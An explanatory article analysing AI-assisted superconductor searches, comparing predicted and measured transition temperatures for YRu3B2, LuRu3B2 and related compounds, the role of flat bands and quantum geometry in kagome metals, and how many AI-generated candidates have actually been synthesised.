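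YRu3B2 might be one of those. Earlier searches by Marques's group ran DFPT only on compounds with a predicted Tc above 5 K. The calculated Tc of YRu3B2 was 6.8 K on the coarse grids of the large search, but only about 1.9 K when Albu Mustaf and colleagues recalculated it on finer ones. With that threshold, a more accurate model would have been more likely to reject it.

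## How close were the predictions to the measurements?

SuperC correctly predicted that both compounds would superconduct, but every Tc it calculated for them was too high. For YRu3B2, the screening of the 1:3:2 family gave a Tc more than eight times the measured value, and a more careful calculation still gave more than twice the measured value.

Albu Mustaf and colleagues did the more careful calculation on finer grids. They also calculated a Tc for LuRu3B2, which the screening had missed.

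| | YRu3B2 | LuRu3B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tc in the screening | 6.8 K | not listed |
| Tc in the later calculation | 1.88 K | 3.27 K |
| Measured Tc | 0.81 K | 0.95 K |
| Later calculation divided by measurement | 2.3 | 3.4 |

Uncertainty in the measurements can't explain errors of this size. The team's samples lost their electrical resistance at 0.84 K for YRu3B2 and 1.04 K for LuRu3B2, close to the values from specific heat. Small changes in composition don't shift Tc much either. When Winiarski and colleagues replaced 5 or 10% of the yttrium in YRu3B2 with scandium, they found a Tc of 0.8 K, compared with 0.63 to 0.7 K for their pure sample.

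The preprint is inconsistent about which prediction belongs to which compound. Its introduction gives 3.37 K for YRu3B2 and 1.88 K for LuRu3B2, while its theory section gives 1.88 K for YRu3B2 and 3.27 K for LuRu3B2. The theory section is almost certainly right. Given the team's calculated λ values, the introduction's numbers would require an average phonon frequency of about 330 K in YRu3B2 and only 100 K in LuRu3B2, which is implausible for such similar crystals. The February 2026 version of the preprint still contains the mistake.

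### Where the 6.8 K came from

For YRu3B2, Deng and colleagues list a λ of 0.74 and an ω_log of 165 K, and they assumed a μ* of 0.10. McMillan's formula then gives:

Tc = (165 / 1.2) × exp[−1.04 × 1.74 / (0.74 − 0.10 × 1.459)] = 137.5 × exp(−3.05) = 6.5 K

The correction for strong coupling raises this to 6.8 K. In the later calculation, λ was only 0.477. Albu Mustaf and colleagues don't give the new ω_log, but their λ and Tc imply a value of about 185 K. The table shows the effect of changing each input separately.

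| Change | λ | ω_log | μ* | Tc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (screening) | 0.74 | 165 K | 0.10 | 6.8 K |
| Weaker coupling | 0.477 | 165 K | 0.10 | 1.7 K |
| Faster vibrations | 0.477 | 185 K | 0.10 | 1.9 K |
| Stronger repulsion | 0.477 | 185 K | 0.13 | 1.1 K |

Most of the error in the 6.8 K prediction therefore came from λ. Albu Mustaf and colleagues attribute the high λ to the coarser grids of the screening. Another possible cause is the screening's smearing width of about 0.4 electronvolts, which mixes in electron states well away from the Fermi level.

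The screening also seems to have underestimated the phonon frequencies. Since λ is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the phonon frequency, an increase from 165 to 185 K would by itself lower λ from 0.74 to about 0.59, a little over half of the total drop.

The choice of μ* could explain much of the remaining error for YRu3B2. The team assumed 0.10 when it predicted Tc but 0.13 when it interpreted its measurements. If it had also used 0.13 for the predictions, they would have been about 1.1 K for YRu3B2 and 2.2 K for LuRu3B2. Albu Mustaf and colleagues found that matching the measured values requires a μ* of about 0.14 for YRu3B2 and 0.17 for LuRu3B2. Winiarski and colleagues give 0.10 to 0.15 as the usual range, which includes the value for YRu3B2 but not the one for LuRu3B2. This suggests that the LuRu3B2 prediction has another source of error as well.

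With a better μ* of 0.14 and the original λ, the screening would still have predicted a Tc of 4.8 K for YRu3B2, so changing μ* alone would not have corrected the prediction.

### Soft vibrations in LuRu3B2

Albu Mustaf and colleagues conclude that their predictions were too high because the crystals are close to a structural change. Near such a change, the calculation makes some vibrations too soft, which inflates λ.

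This explanation fits LuRu3B2 better than YRu3B2. In the calculations, the two compounds have almost the same density of states at the Fermi level, and the strength of the most important coupling between electrons and ruthenium vibrations differs by only 2%. Yet λ is 18% larger in LuRu3B2. Because λ depends on the square of the coupling strength, that difference raises it by about 5%, and softer vibrations probably account for most of the rest.

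Some of this softness may be real. The team's specific-heat data imply a Debye temperature of about 290 K for LuRu3B2, lower than the roughly 380 K expected if the crystal differed from YRu3B2 only in the greater mass of lutetium.

But soft vibrations can't be the whole explanation. The team had already used extra smearing to remove the instability in LuRu3B2, and the predicted Tc was still 3.4 times too high. The team reports no such instability in YRu3B2.

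A more detailed calculation in the same paper doesn't remove the error either. It treats different groups of electrons separately and gives a superconducting gap of about 0.8 meV for the most strongly coupled group. In BCS theory, that gap corresponds to a Tc of about 5 K, while the measured Tc values correspond to gaps of only 0.12 to 0.14 meV. The relation between gap and Tc is less exact in a material with more than one gap, but that probably doesn't explain a roughly sixfold difference.

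### Do the coupling constants agree?

Albu Mustaf and colleagues describe their calculated λ values as very close to the estimates from experiment. For YRu3B2, the calculated value is 0.477 and the estimate is 0.44. For LuRu3B2, the calculated value of 0.561 is 37% higher than the estimate of 0.41, which does not seem very close.

The estimates use the preprint's two Debye temperatures, which are probably swapped and remain uncorrected in the February version. Swapping them back would change the estimates to 0.41 for YRu3B2 and 0.45 for LuRu3B2, making the calculated values 15% and 25% too high, respectively.

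Even this comparison overstates the agreement, because the team did not measure λ directly. They calculated it from the measured Tc with a version of McMillan's formula, so comparing the predicted and experimental values of λ largely repeats the comparison of Tc, with errors that look smaller. When coupling is this weak, an error of 15 or 20% in λ can double Tc.

The estimated λ also depends on μ*. For YRu3B2, Winiarski and colleagues report a λ of 0.35 with a μ* of 0.10, and 0.43 with a μ* of 0.15. SuperC used a μ* of 0.10 for its predictions. With that value and the corrected Debye temperatures, SuperC's own measurements give a λ of 0.36 for YRu3B2 and 0.40 for LuRu3B2, which makes the calculated values 31% and 42% too high.

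The specific heat provides a check on λ that doesn't depend on Tc or μ*. Well below the Debye temperature, the electrons' contribution divided by temperature is proportional to the density of states multiplied by 1 + λ. For YRu3B2, the team measured this ratio as 15.1 millijoules per mole per kelvin squared. But the density of states it calculated, about 3.5 states per electronvolt for each of the two spin directions, would give 16.7 even if λ were zero. If 3.5 is instead the total for both directions, λ would have to be about 0.8 to match the measurement. Neither result is compatible with a λ of about 0.4. If the calculated density of states is too high, that could help explain why the calculated λ is also too high, but the published numbers aren't enough to tell.

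### How the screening did on known relatives

Laboratories had already tested several other compounds on the list of candidates, which gives some idea of how reliable the screening was.

| Compound | Tc in the screening | Measured Tc |
|---|---|---|
| LaIr3Ga2 | 6.9 K | 5.2 K |
| YRu3B2 | 6.8 K | 0.6–0.8 K |
| LaRu3B2 | 6.2 K | none found down to 1.2 K |
| YRh3B2 | 4.6 K | none found down to 1.5 K |

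The predicted Tc for LaIr3Ga2 is good by the standards of such calculations. But the screening gave almost the same Tc for YRu3B2, whose measured Tc is less than a sixth of that of LaIr3Ga2.

LaIr3Ga2 has much stronger coupling, with a calculated λ of 1.10, so its Tc is less sensitive to errors in λ. A λ 18% too high would explain the whole difference between the predicted Tc of 6.9 K and the measured 5.2 K. In the later calculation for YRu3B2, an error of about the same size in λ is enough to make the predicted Tc more than twice the measured value. The original λ for YRu3B2, 0.74, was about 80% above the value that would give the measured Tc.

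The evidence on LaRu3B2 comes from the 1980 experiments by Ku's group. Gaggl and colleagues note that the sample was La0.9Ru3B2, with a tenth of the lanthanum missing. This might have lowered Tc, but a drop from 6.2 K to below 1.2 K would be surprising.

The screening can't be tested against LaRu3Si2, the best superconductor in the family, or YRu3Si2, because neither is among the listed candidates. Gaggl and colleagues expect a distorted kagome lattice in all the family's ruthenium silicides but not in the ruthenium borides, so the screening probably excluded the silicides for having imaginary phonon modes.

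### Magnetic atoms among the candidates

Many of the highest predictions are also for compounds likely to contain magnetic atoms, which can break Cooper pairs. Of the 20 highest predictions for compounds within 30 meV per atom of the convex hull, 13 are for ones containing cerium, praseodymium, neodymium, promethium, samarium, terbium, erbium or thulium. Atoms of these rare-earth elements usually have a partly filled inner shell of f electrons, which makes them magnetic. Yttrium, lanthanum and lutetium don't have this problem, because their f shells are either empty or full.

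Deng and colleagues kept only compounds that were nonmagnetic in their calculations, but many doubtful ones evidently passed this filter. The predicted transition temperatures of the ruthenium borides vary little, from 5.9 K for CeRu3B2 to 6.9 K for TbRu3B2, and the compounds of the nonmagnetic elements lanthanum and yttrium fall within that range, at 6.2 and 6.8 K. This suggests that the calculations treated the f electrons as inert, a common simplification for rare earths, in which case they could not have detected the magnetism of those electrons.

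Some of these compounds may still superconduct, as CeRu3Si2 does even though cerium is often magnetic. But the ruthenium borides of dysprosium, erbium and thulium tend to become magnetic, and terbium's may too, since terbium is next to dysprosium in the periodic table. PmRu3B2, with a predicted Tc of 6.7 K, is impractical because every isotope of promethium is radioactive.

The seven nonmagnetic candidates in the top 20 include LaIr3Ga2, YRu3B2 and LaRu3B2. Of these three, only LaIr3Ga2 has a measured Tc close to the prediction. The screening's total of 428 candidates is therefore a poor estimate of how many useful superconductors the family contains.

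### Why the highest predictions are usually too high

Suppose that 30 of 3,000 compounds have a Tc above 5 K and that a calculation identifies all of them, but large errors also put 1% of the others above 5 K. Those errors add about 30 compounds to the list of candidates, so about half of the list is wrong even though the calculation classifies 99% of the compounds correctly.

Underestimates don't offset these errors, because a compound whose predicted Tc is too low doesn't make the list, so no laboratory tests it.

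The numbers in this example are invented, but the real search was similarly lopsided. Only 58 of the 3,063 compounds had a predicted Tc above 5 K, so the compounds that an error could push onto the list far outnumbered those that belonged there. Coarse grids can make the predicted Tc too low or too high, and YRu3B2 was near the top of the list partly because its predicted Tc was too high.

Selection doesn't explain all of the error. The calculated Tc of LuRu3B2 was 3.4 times the measured value, even though SuperC did not pick the compound for a high prediction in the screening. For YRu3B2, recalculating on finer grids should have removed most of the selection effect, because a new calculation doesn't repeat the chance numerical errors of the old one. Nepal and Wang's separate calculation on a fine grid gave 2.12 K, close to SuperC's 1.88 K. Both results are more than twice the measured value,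 so the remaining error probably comes from assumptions the two groups shared.

### Finding superconductors and ranking them

Aalto University calls the discovery paper a proof of concept. This is reasonable if the concept is that calculations can identify superconductors, as they did with YRu3B2.

Predicting that a metal will superconduct at some temperature is much easier than predicting its Tc, and chemists already knew of several superconductors in this family. Albu Mustaf and colleagues report only their two successes, so it isn't clear whether they made other candidates that failed. Anyone who took the predicted Tc of 6.8 K literally would have had a good reason to drop YRu3B2, because an experiment in 1980 had already ruled out superconductivity at that temperature.

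The screening was poor at ranking compounds by Tc, at least among the few that laboratories have tested. A compound with a predicted Tc of nearly 7 K could turn out to have a Tc of 5 K, or one below 1 K. Researchers looking for the highest possible Tc could therefore spend months making the wrong materials.

The later calculations did better, giving λ values that rank the three compounds in the same order as their measured critical temperatures (0.83 for LaRu3Si2, 0.56 for LuRu3B2 and 0.48 for YRu3B2). Three compounds are too few to show that the ranking is reliable, since a random guess would get the order right one time in six. But the improvement suggests that SuperC should recalculate its best candidates on finer grids before making any more of them. This would be manageable for the 58 compounds with a predicted Tc above 5 K, and the team could first remove those with magnetic rare earths.

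## Do flat bands explain the superconductivity of these compounds?

Flat bands only partly explain the superconductivity of YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2. In its press release, Aalto University attributes the superconductivity of both compounds to electrons that form flat bands, but the calculations in the discovery paper support a weaker claim. Electrons from one nearly flat band probably account for most of the pairing, but that band is wider than in the related compound LaRu3Si2, which helps explain why the two new compounds have a much lower Tc. The special mechanism that Päivi Törmä's group proposed for flat bands plays almost no role.

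### How a kagome lattice traps electrons

An electron in a crystal behaves as a wave that spreads by hopping from atom to atom. Suppose the wave has the same strength on all six atoms around one hexagon of a kagome lattice, but its sign alternates from one atom to the next. Each atom just outside the hexagon forms a triangle with two neighbouring atoms of the hexagon. The waves arriving from those two atoms have opposite signs and cancel, so the electron can't leave the hexagon.

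The same pattern works on every hexagon and always has the same energy. These trapped states can combine into waves of any momentum, all with that same energy, which makes the band flat. In the simplest model, with one orbital per atom, a kagome layer has three bands, and one of them is perfectly flat.

In a real crystal the cancellation is incomplete, because electrons also hop to more distant atoms and between layers. *Chemical enhancement of superconductivity in LaRu3Si2* (Misawa, Kriener and colleagues, 2025) notes that the energy of flat bands in kagome metals often varies strongly for electrons moving between layers. Physicists call such bands quasi-flat.

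### Why a flat band could raise Tc

A flat band has a very high density of states, and in BCS theory Tc depends exponentially on the product of the density of states and the attraction between electrons. If this product is 0.2, halving the attraction lowers Tc by a factor of about 150. Peotta and Törmä (2015), in *Superfluidity in topologically nontrivial flat bands*, explain that when the attraction is much larger than the width of the band, Tc is instead proportional to the attraction, so halving the attraction only halves Tc.

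Grigory Volovik, Nikolai Kopnin and Tero Heikkilä had already predicted flat-band superconductivity at the surface of a certain kind of graphite, according to Aalto University's *The route to high temperature superconductivity goes through the flat band*. But many earlier studies did not address whether the paired electrons could carry a current.

The superfluid weight, D_s, measures how well a superconductor carries current without resistance. For a single ordinary band at absolute zero, it is:

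D_s = e² × n / m

Here e is the electron's charge, n is the number of electrons per unit volume, and m is their effective mass, which is larger when they are harder to accelerate. In a flat band the effective mass is infinite, so D_s is zero. Cooper pairs would form but not move, so the material would not be a superconductor.

### How quantum geometry could let the pairs move

Peotta and Törmä showed that this formula is incomplete for a crystal with several bands. The superfluid weight then has two parts:

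D_s = D_conv + D_geom

The conventional part, D_conv, depends on how steeply the bands rise and fall with momentum, and it is zero in a flat band. The geometric part, D_geom, can be nonzero even in a flat band. It depends on quantum geometry, which describes how much the electron states in a band differ from one another.

A kagome layer has three atoms in its repeating unit, and how an electron's wave divides among them can change with the electron's momentum. *Quantum geometry in superfluidity and superconductivity* (Peotta, Huhtinen and Törmä, 2023) defines the distance between two states as 2 × (1 − F), where F is 1 for identical states and 0 for states with no overlap. The quantum metric is this distance between states with almost the same momentum. If each electron stays on its own isolated atom, the division never changes, the metric is zero and no current can flow.

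Neighbouring hexagons share an atom, so their trapped states overlap. A single electron still can't escape, but two electrons that attract each other on the shared atom can move together to the next hexagon.

The 2015 paper guaranteed a minimum superfluid weight only for flat bands with a nonzero Chern number, an integer that describes how the states twist as momentum changes. *Band geometry, Berry curvature and superfluid weight* (2016) extended the theory to bands that are not flat and explained why D_geom can be nonzero when the Chern number is zero. These early results relied on a mean-field approximation, in which each electron responds only to the average effect of the others. Later studies went beyond this approximation, according to *Flat bands in condensed-matter systems* (2025).

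Experimental tests have focused on graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms. Two or three sheets stacked at a slight angle to each other can have extremely narrow bands. *Quantum geometry in correlated electron phases* (2025) cites a 2023 report of experimental evidence for the geometric mechanism in such a material, and two 2025 measurements of superfluid weight. The theory therefore has some experimental support, but from a very different kind of material than YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2.

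### A band that is not very flat

The quasi-flat band in YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2 comes from ruthenium's d(x²−y²) orbital. Albu Mustaf and colleagues compared it with the same band in LaRu3Si2.

| | YRu3B2 | LuRu3B2 | LaRu3Si2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated distance between kagome layers | 0.303 nm | 0.301 nm | 0.358 nm |
| Width of the quasi-flat band | about 0.7 eV | about 0.7 eV | about 0.3 eV |
| Density of states at the Fermi level, per eV | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
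| Part from the quasi-flat band | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.59 |
| Measured Tc | 0.81 K | 0.95 K | about 7 K |

Yttrium, lutetium and boron atoms are smaller than the lanthanum and silicon atoms they replace in LaRu3Si2, so the crystal shrinks and its layers move closer together. Electrons then hop more easily, which widens the band and lowers the density of states. The quasi-flat band supplies about 21% of the states at the Fermi level in YRu3B2, compared with 30% in LaRu3Si2. Another ruthenium orbital, d(xz), supplies about 32% in YRu3B2. Winiarski and colleagues also calculated the bands of YRu3B2 and saw no obvious flat band, although the bands crossing the Fermi level are not very steep.

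The absolute numbers are less certain than the comparison. Albu Mustaf and colleagues give the density of states for one spin direction, but Misawa and colleagues calculated only 2.9 for LaRu3Si2 on the same basis, about half of SuperC's 5.3. SuperC's figures may therefore be totals for both spin directions.

Electrons in the quasi-flat band still seem to matter most for pairing. In SuperC's most detailed calculation, their gap is about 0.8 meV, while the gap for the d(xz) electrons is only about 0.1 meV. A simpler model that assumed the same attraction in every orbital gave the d(xz) electrons a slightly larger gap. The quasi-flat band therefore matters because its electrons couple more strongly to the crystal's vibrations, not because it has an unusually large number of states.

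How far it dominates is less clear. Albu Mustaf and colleagues estimate that the d(xz) electrons contribute about a quarter as much to λ. But in YRu3B2 these electrons couple 62% as strongly and have 1.5 times as many states. Since λ depends on the square of the coupling, by the paper's formula they contribute more than half as much.

Aalto's statement is therefore defensible if it means that electrons from this band take part in the pairing, but misleading if it means that the band's flatness causes the superconductivity, because the compounds have a less flat band than LaRu3Si2 and a much lower Tc.

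### Almost all of the current is conventional

In the discovery paper, Albu Mustaf and colleagues also tested the geometric mechanism directly. For currents within the kagome layers of YRu3B2, they calculated a conventional superfluid weight of 7.8 × 10²⁰ and a geometric one of 2.6 × 10¹⁶, both in units of 1/(henry × metre). The geometric part is smaller by a factor of 30,000 in YRu3B2 and nearly 100,000 in LuRu3B2.

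The geometric part becomes important only when the superconducting gap is at least comparable to the width of the band. Pairing mainly affects electrons whose energy is within about one gap of the Fermi level. In these compounds the gap is about 0.1 meV, while the quasi-flat band is about 700 meV wide. The electrons that pair are already mobile, so they can carry a current without help from quantum geometry.

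Errors in the calculation are unlikely to change this conclusion. When the team raised the gap to 2 meV, the geometric part grew about a hundredfold but was still negligible. The calculated conventional part may be too large. It corresponds to a magnetic field penetrating 32 nanometres into YRu3B2, whereas the measured lower critical field corresponds to 198 nanometres. Superfluid weight is inversely proportional to the square of this depth, so the true value could be almost 40 times smaller than calculated, perhaps because of disorder in the samples. Even then, the calculated geometric part would be only about 0.1% of the total.

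Quantum geometry matters little in LaRu3Si2 either. In a simplified model of its quasi-flat band, Deng and colleagues found that the geometric part was about 1% of the superfluid weight when the superconducting gap was 5 meV. The geometric part became comparable to the conventional part only at a gap of about 100 meV, which would correspond to a Tc of more than 600 K by the usual BCS relation.

### Why LaRu3Si2 has a higher Tc

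Deng and colleagues attribute most of the pairing in LaRu3Si2 to one kind of vibration, in which ruthenium atoms move towards and away from the centres of the hexagons. The atoms can also move at right angles to this within the same layer, towards the centres of the triangles. The two motions couple almost equally strongly to electrons in the quasi-flat band.

They differ in frequency. The team modelled the kagome lattice as balls joined by springs and found that motion towards the hexagons stretches the springs less, so its frequency is about half as high. λ is inversely proportional to the square of the frequency, so this motion should contribute about four times as much. The full quantum-mechanical calculation gave the same ratio. The explanation depends only on the shape of the lattice, so it should apply to other kagome metals too.

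It does seem to apply to the new compounds. The most important coupling between ruthenium electrons and vibrations is nearly the same in all three compounds, but they differ in density of states and crystal stiffness. If λ is proportional to the density of states, the lower density of states in YRu3B2 would by itself reduce λ from 0.83 to about 0.55. Stiffer vibrations could account for the remaining drop to 0.48.

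Misawa and colleagues tested the role of the band by replacing up to 7% of the silicon in LaRu3Si2 with germanium. The larger germanium atoms pushed the kagome layers apart without noticeably stretching them sideways. Tc rose from about 6.7 K in the pure compound to 7.1 K, and specific-heat measurements indicated a higher density of states. The team's calculations suggest that the wider spacing made the band flatter and brought it closer to the Fermi level.

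This is good evidence that a flatter band can raise Tc, although the increase was only about 6%. The team could explain the increase with McMillan's formula, so it does not require a new theory of superconductivity.

### The risk of magnetism

An obvious way to raise Tc further would be to move the Fermi level into the flat band. In LaRu3Si2 the peak in the density of states is about 150 meV below the Fermi level, so removing electrons would lower the Fermi level towards it.

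A partly filled flat band tends to become magnetic. Electrons with parallel spins keep further apart, which reduces their repulsion. Aligning the spins usually forces some electrons into states of higher energy, but in a flat band all the states have nearly the same energy. Bernevig and co-workers (2025), in *Ferromagnetism vs. Antiferromagnetism in Narrow-Band Systems*, calculated that quantum geometry generally favours this alignment in narrow, half-filled bands. The quantum geometry that could let a flat band carry a supercurrent if electrons attract each other can thus make the material ferromagnetic if they repel.

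Deng and colleagues note that in two other large families of kagome metals, a flat band near the Fermi level almost always leads to magnetism, which splits the band and pushes it away from that level. They describe LaRu3Si2 and its relatives as the only known kagome metals that have a flat band near the Fermi level, superconduct at ordinary pressure and show no magnetic order. In their calculations, LaRu3Si2 stays nonmagnetic if it loses up to about one electron per repeating unit, but it becomes ferromagnetic and its crystal unstable if it loses many more.

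The magnetic relatives cited as further support, such as ErRu3B2, are weak evidence because their rare-earth atoms are usually magnetic anyway. YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2 have the same number of outer electrons as these relatives but superconduct.

### Flat bands as a guide for searching

SuperC's search of the 1:3:2 family began with the idea of removing electrons from LaRu3Si2. Boron has one outer electron fewer than silicon, so YRu3B2 has two fewer per repeating unit. But Albu Mustaf and colleagues found that the electrons had been lost from other ruthenium bands, not from the quasi-flat band. The smaller spacing between layers also made the quasi-flat band wider. The germanium experiment suggests trying larger atoms, which keep the layers farther apart.

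It isn't clear that kagome crystals are an especially good place to look for conventional superconductors. Of the 3,063 compounds in SuperC's screening, 1.9% had a predicted Tc above 5 K, compared with about 10% of the training set in the 2023 search by Cerqueira, Sanna and Marques. The comparison is biased against kagome compounds, because the training set was weighted towards compounds with a high density of states and fast vibrations, and excluded unstable crystals. But the comparison provides no evidence that the lattice alone is a better guide than those two properties, which researchers can calculate or estimate for any crystal.

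Searching for superconductors that depend on quantum geometry would require a different kind of screening. McMillan's formula estimates the temperature at which electrons pair, but it doesn't include the superfluid weight, so it can't show whether pairs in a very flat band could carry a current. Kaja Hiorth, a doctoral researcher in Törmä's group, is developing machine-learning methods to calculate superfluid weight, according to Aalto University.

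Such a search would also need crystals with much narrower bands. Misawa and colleagues mention that chemists could isolate the kagome layers from one another or use lattices in which the waves cancel in all three dimensions. Experimenters have already observed such three-dimensional flat bands in the metal CaNi2.

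## How many candidates have AI searches produced, and how many have been made?

AI searches have produced about 70,000 candidate superconductors, but the teams behind them have confirmed only about ten new superconductors in the laboratory. A trained model can assess a crystal in a fraction of a second, while making and measuring one can take weeks.

### Where "thousands" and "billions" come from

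The claim that SuperC's method could yield thousands more superconductors comes from the headline of Aalto University's press release, whose text doesn't explain the number. In the release, Törmä says instead that machine learning may make it possible to process billions of materials. Zhu and Xu repeated the figure of billions in their report for Xinhua and correctly described it as the number of materials that researchers could screen.

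In September, Aalto University's magazine reported that researchers had already proposed "thousands" of candidates and that two of them had been made.

Four separate numbers are useful for comparing searches: how many materials a team screened, how many candidates it predicted, how many compounds it tried to make, and how many of those superconducted. Törmä's figure of billions refers to materials to screen, while the thousands in the headline are superconductors that nobody has made yet.

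### Two compounds from a list of 741

The BEE-NET search at the University of Florida produced 741 candidates, 69 of them with a calculated Tc of 20 K or more. Gibson and colleagues made two, both versions of Be2Nb3 with hafnium replacing some of the niobium. In choosing what to make, they looked for a high calculated Tc, a small distance to the convex hull and a closely related compound already known to superconduct.

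| | Be2Hf2Nb | Be2HfNb2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the hull, per atom | 94 meV | 62 meV |
| Tc in the search | 14.9 K | 7.5 K |
| Tc after a finer calculation with a higher μ* | 9.3 K | 5.1 K |
| Measured Tc | 3.18 K | 4.24 K |

Both compounds superconduct, but below the 5 K that the search used as its threshold.

The samples were difficult to make because beryllium evaporates quickly at the temperature where the mixture melts, above 1,500 °C. A half-gram sample needs only about 40 milligrams of beryllium. The team started with at least five times that amount and melted the sample repeatedly until the excess had evaporated.

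X-rays then showed that hafnium and niobium atoms, which are similar in size, had mixed on some of the sites in Be2Hf2Nb instead of occupying separate ones as predicted. The team calculated Tc for several mixed arrangements and found that all the stable ones should still superconduct, at 4.2 K or more.

### Generating new crystals

A generative model can produce new arrangements of atoms, which swapping elements in known crystals can't do. Prakash, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Diffusion for the Discovery of New Superconductors*, used a diffusion model, the type of AI behind many image generators. To train one, researchers add random noise to the structures of real crystals, shifting the atoms and scrambling the elements, and the model learns to estimate that noise. A program can then start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until a plausible crystal remains.

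The team trained its model on about two million structures from the Alexandria database and then on 7,183 compounds with a calculated Tc. To steer it towards a chosen Tc, they combined two estimates of the noise at every step:

ε = (1 + w) × ε_target − w × ε_free

Here ε_target is the model's estimate when it receives the desired Tc as an input, ε_free is its estimate without it, and w sets the steering strength. With w = 2, the formula exaggerates the target's effect.

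The predicted Tc of the generated crystals shifted towards 10 K when that was the target, but the model still produced mostly low-Tc crystals when the target was 110 K, far outside the training data.

It isn't clear how much a model can learn about structure from Tc. *AtomBench* (Campbell, Romero and Choudhary, 2025) compared four generative models on an easier task, reconstructing known crystals from partial information. Two of the models could take Tc as an input, but including it did not consistently make their structures more accurate. A single temperature probably adds little information about atomic positions beyond what can be inferred from the composition.

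Prakash and colleagues generated 200,000 structures, of which 34,027 were unique and new. Screening with models and DFT calculations left 6,173 metals that were within 200 meV per atom of the convex hull and had a predicted Tc above 5 K. Of these, 1,818 had no imaginary phonon modes, and full calculations gave 773 candidates with a Tc above 5 K.

That is 2.3% of the unique structures, compared with 0.017% for element swapping in the BEE-NET search. The team calls this a 135-fold improvement. Including duplicates and known structures lowers the rate to 0.4%, still about 23 times that of element swapping. Both comparisons use only calculated results, not experiments.

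### Eighteen attempts in the laboratory

The same team then tried to make some of the candidates and published its failures. To find compounds that would be easy to make, it kept only those with three elements and removed any that contained radioactive technetium or an element that would boil off in an electric arc. It also removed variants of a family that others had studied for decades. This left 46 compounds, of which only two were on or below the hull. The team tried to make both, and 16 of those above it.

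Nine of the 18 samples superconducted above 4.2 K. But the team used X-rays to examine those nine and the two compounds predicted to be stable, and none of the 11 matched its predicted crystal structure well. They were mostly alloys with the metals mixed at random, or mixtures of such alloys and simpler known compounds.

Nb2TaZr, for example, had a predicted Tc of 19.6 K, but the sample intended to be that compound had a measured Tc of 9.7 K. Ordinary alloys of niobium and zirconium superconduct at about 8 to 11 K, so they could explain the result without a new compound. The sample intended to be Re4TaZr contained ZrRe2, a known superconductor with a Tc of 6.4 K. The experiment produced nine superconducting samples but confirmed none of the predicted compounds, a failure that magnetization measurements alone might not have revealed.

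### ElementsClaw and its 68,000 candidates

Most of the 70,000 candidates come from ElementsClaw, an AI agent developed by Renmin University of China, Alibaba's DAMO Academy and partners. An agent is a language model that plans a task and calls other programs to carry it out. The main program ElementsClaw calls is Elements, a neural network with a billion adjustable numbers. Li, Rong and colleagues (2026) trained it on 125 million crystals and molecules, as they report in *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery*. It learned to remove noise from structures at rest, as a diffusion model does, and to predict energies and forces for structures away from rest.

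The team then trained specialised versions of Elements. One predicts Tc, with an average error of 0.99 K compared with DFPT. Another estimates stability, and a third generates crystal structures.

The search began with about 72,000 crystals from two databases. The model predicted a Tc above 4 K for 1,524 of them. The language model GPT-5 searched the literature for evidence of superconductivity in each of these, and the researchers checked its findings. They counted 158 superconductors, 385 materials that don't superconduct and 981 with no clear evidence. Of the 158 superconductors, 66 were missing from SuperCon3D, a standard database that links measured superconductors to their crystal structures.

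Li and colleagues used the 158 successes and 385 failures to train a fourth version of Elements, which classifies materials as superconductors or not. Its results pointed to two groups of compounds, one made of hafnium, zirconium and rhenium, the other of zirconium, vanadium and rhenium. The team made eight compositions, including a later addition that contained scandium.

| Composition | Origin | Result |
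|---|---|---|
| Zr3ScRe8 | The list of 68,000 candidates | Tc of 6.5 K |
| HfZrRe4 | Generated by the model | 5.9 K |
| HfZr3Re8 | Generated by the model | 5.9 K |
| Hf3ZrRe8 | Generated by the model | 5.7 K |
| Zr4VRe7 | Database entry with a corrected structure | 3.5 K |
| Hf21Re25 | Database entry | 2.5 K |
| Zr2VRe3 | Database entry | No bulk superconductivity |
| HfZrRe | Control that the model rejected as unstable | Separated into several phases |

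The paper's abstract reports four new superconductors, but the results include six, perhaps because two of the generated compositions closely resemble HfZrRe4. One of the failures, Zr2VRe3, had a high predicted Tc and formed the right crystal structure, but only about 0.3% of the sample expelled a magnetic field. Li and colleagues attribute this to magnetic vanadium atoms, which the training data did not account for.

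The six materials are less novel than the size of the search suggests. ZrRe2 has one zirconium atom for every two rhenium atoms. Zr3ScRe8 and the three generated compositions have the same proportions, with scandium or hafnium replacing some of the zirconium, and Zr4VRe7 fits too if vanadium replaces some of the rhenium. The agent had identified ZrRe2 and HfRe2 as known superconductors. The highest new Tc, 6.5 K, is almost the same as that of ZrRe2. A chemist could have tried these substitutions without AI, though the model's predictions of which compositions would form a single phase did help.

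After testing most of the compounds, the team ran the models on 2.4 million crystals, which produced the 68,000 candidates and took 28 hours of computing on a graphics processor (GPU). The researchers then searched the results for relatives of the compounds that had worked and chose Zr3ScRe8, which had a predicted Tc above 9 K.

News reports obscured this order of events. Chang (2026), in *Can Alibaba’s AI transform superconducting materials discovery?*, reported the four superconductors for the South China Morning Post on 3 July, within a week of Aalto's press release. Zhao (2026), in *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性* ("Researchers predict superconductors with AI; four have been made and superconduct"), wrote that the team had made four of the 68,000. The team had picked only one of those four from that list.

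ElementsClaw is fast enough to make screening Törmä's billions of materials look realistic. At 24 crystals a second, a billion would take about 11,700 GPU-hours, or five days on 100 GPUs. This assumes that the atoms are already in their resting positions. New structures take longer because they have to be relaxed first. Gibson and colleagues estimated that their workflow could screen tens of millions of new materials a month, so a billion would take years. But if the model selected the same share of a billion crystals as it did of the 2.4 million, there would be 28 million candidates, and faster screening would not help researchers choose which to make.

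### A search that did not rely on machine learning

Bercx and colleagues, by contrast, listed only 24 candidates. They started from databases with over 900,000 structures of materials already made or found in nature, selected 4,533 nonmagnetic metals and calculated the coupling with DFPT, without using a model to predict Tc.

NCCR MARVEL's article on the search first lists the 24 candidates as having a Tc above 20 K, but later gives above 10 K, which matches the paper. The candidates include TaRu3C, with a predicted Tc of 25.0 K, and ZrRuSb, with 11.1 K. The article also gives 61.6 K for BaB2, but only for a version with some of its electrons removed, which chemists would have to make by changing its composition.

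The team also tested how sensitive its predicted Tc values were to small shifts in the Fermi level. Defects in a real sample cause such shifts by adding or removing a few electrons. If the calculated Tc drops sharply after a small shift, researchers may never observe it in the laboratory. Most other searches don't include this check, although it could help chemists choose what to make.

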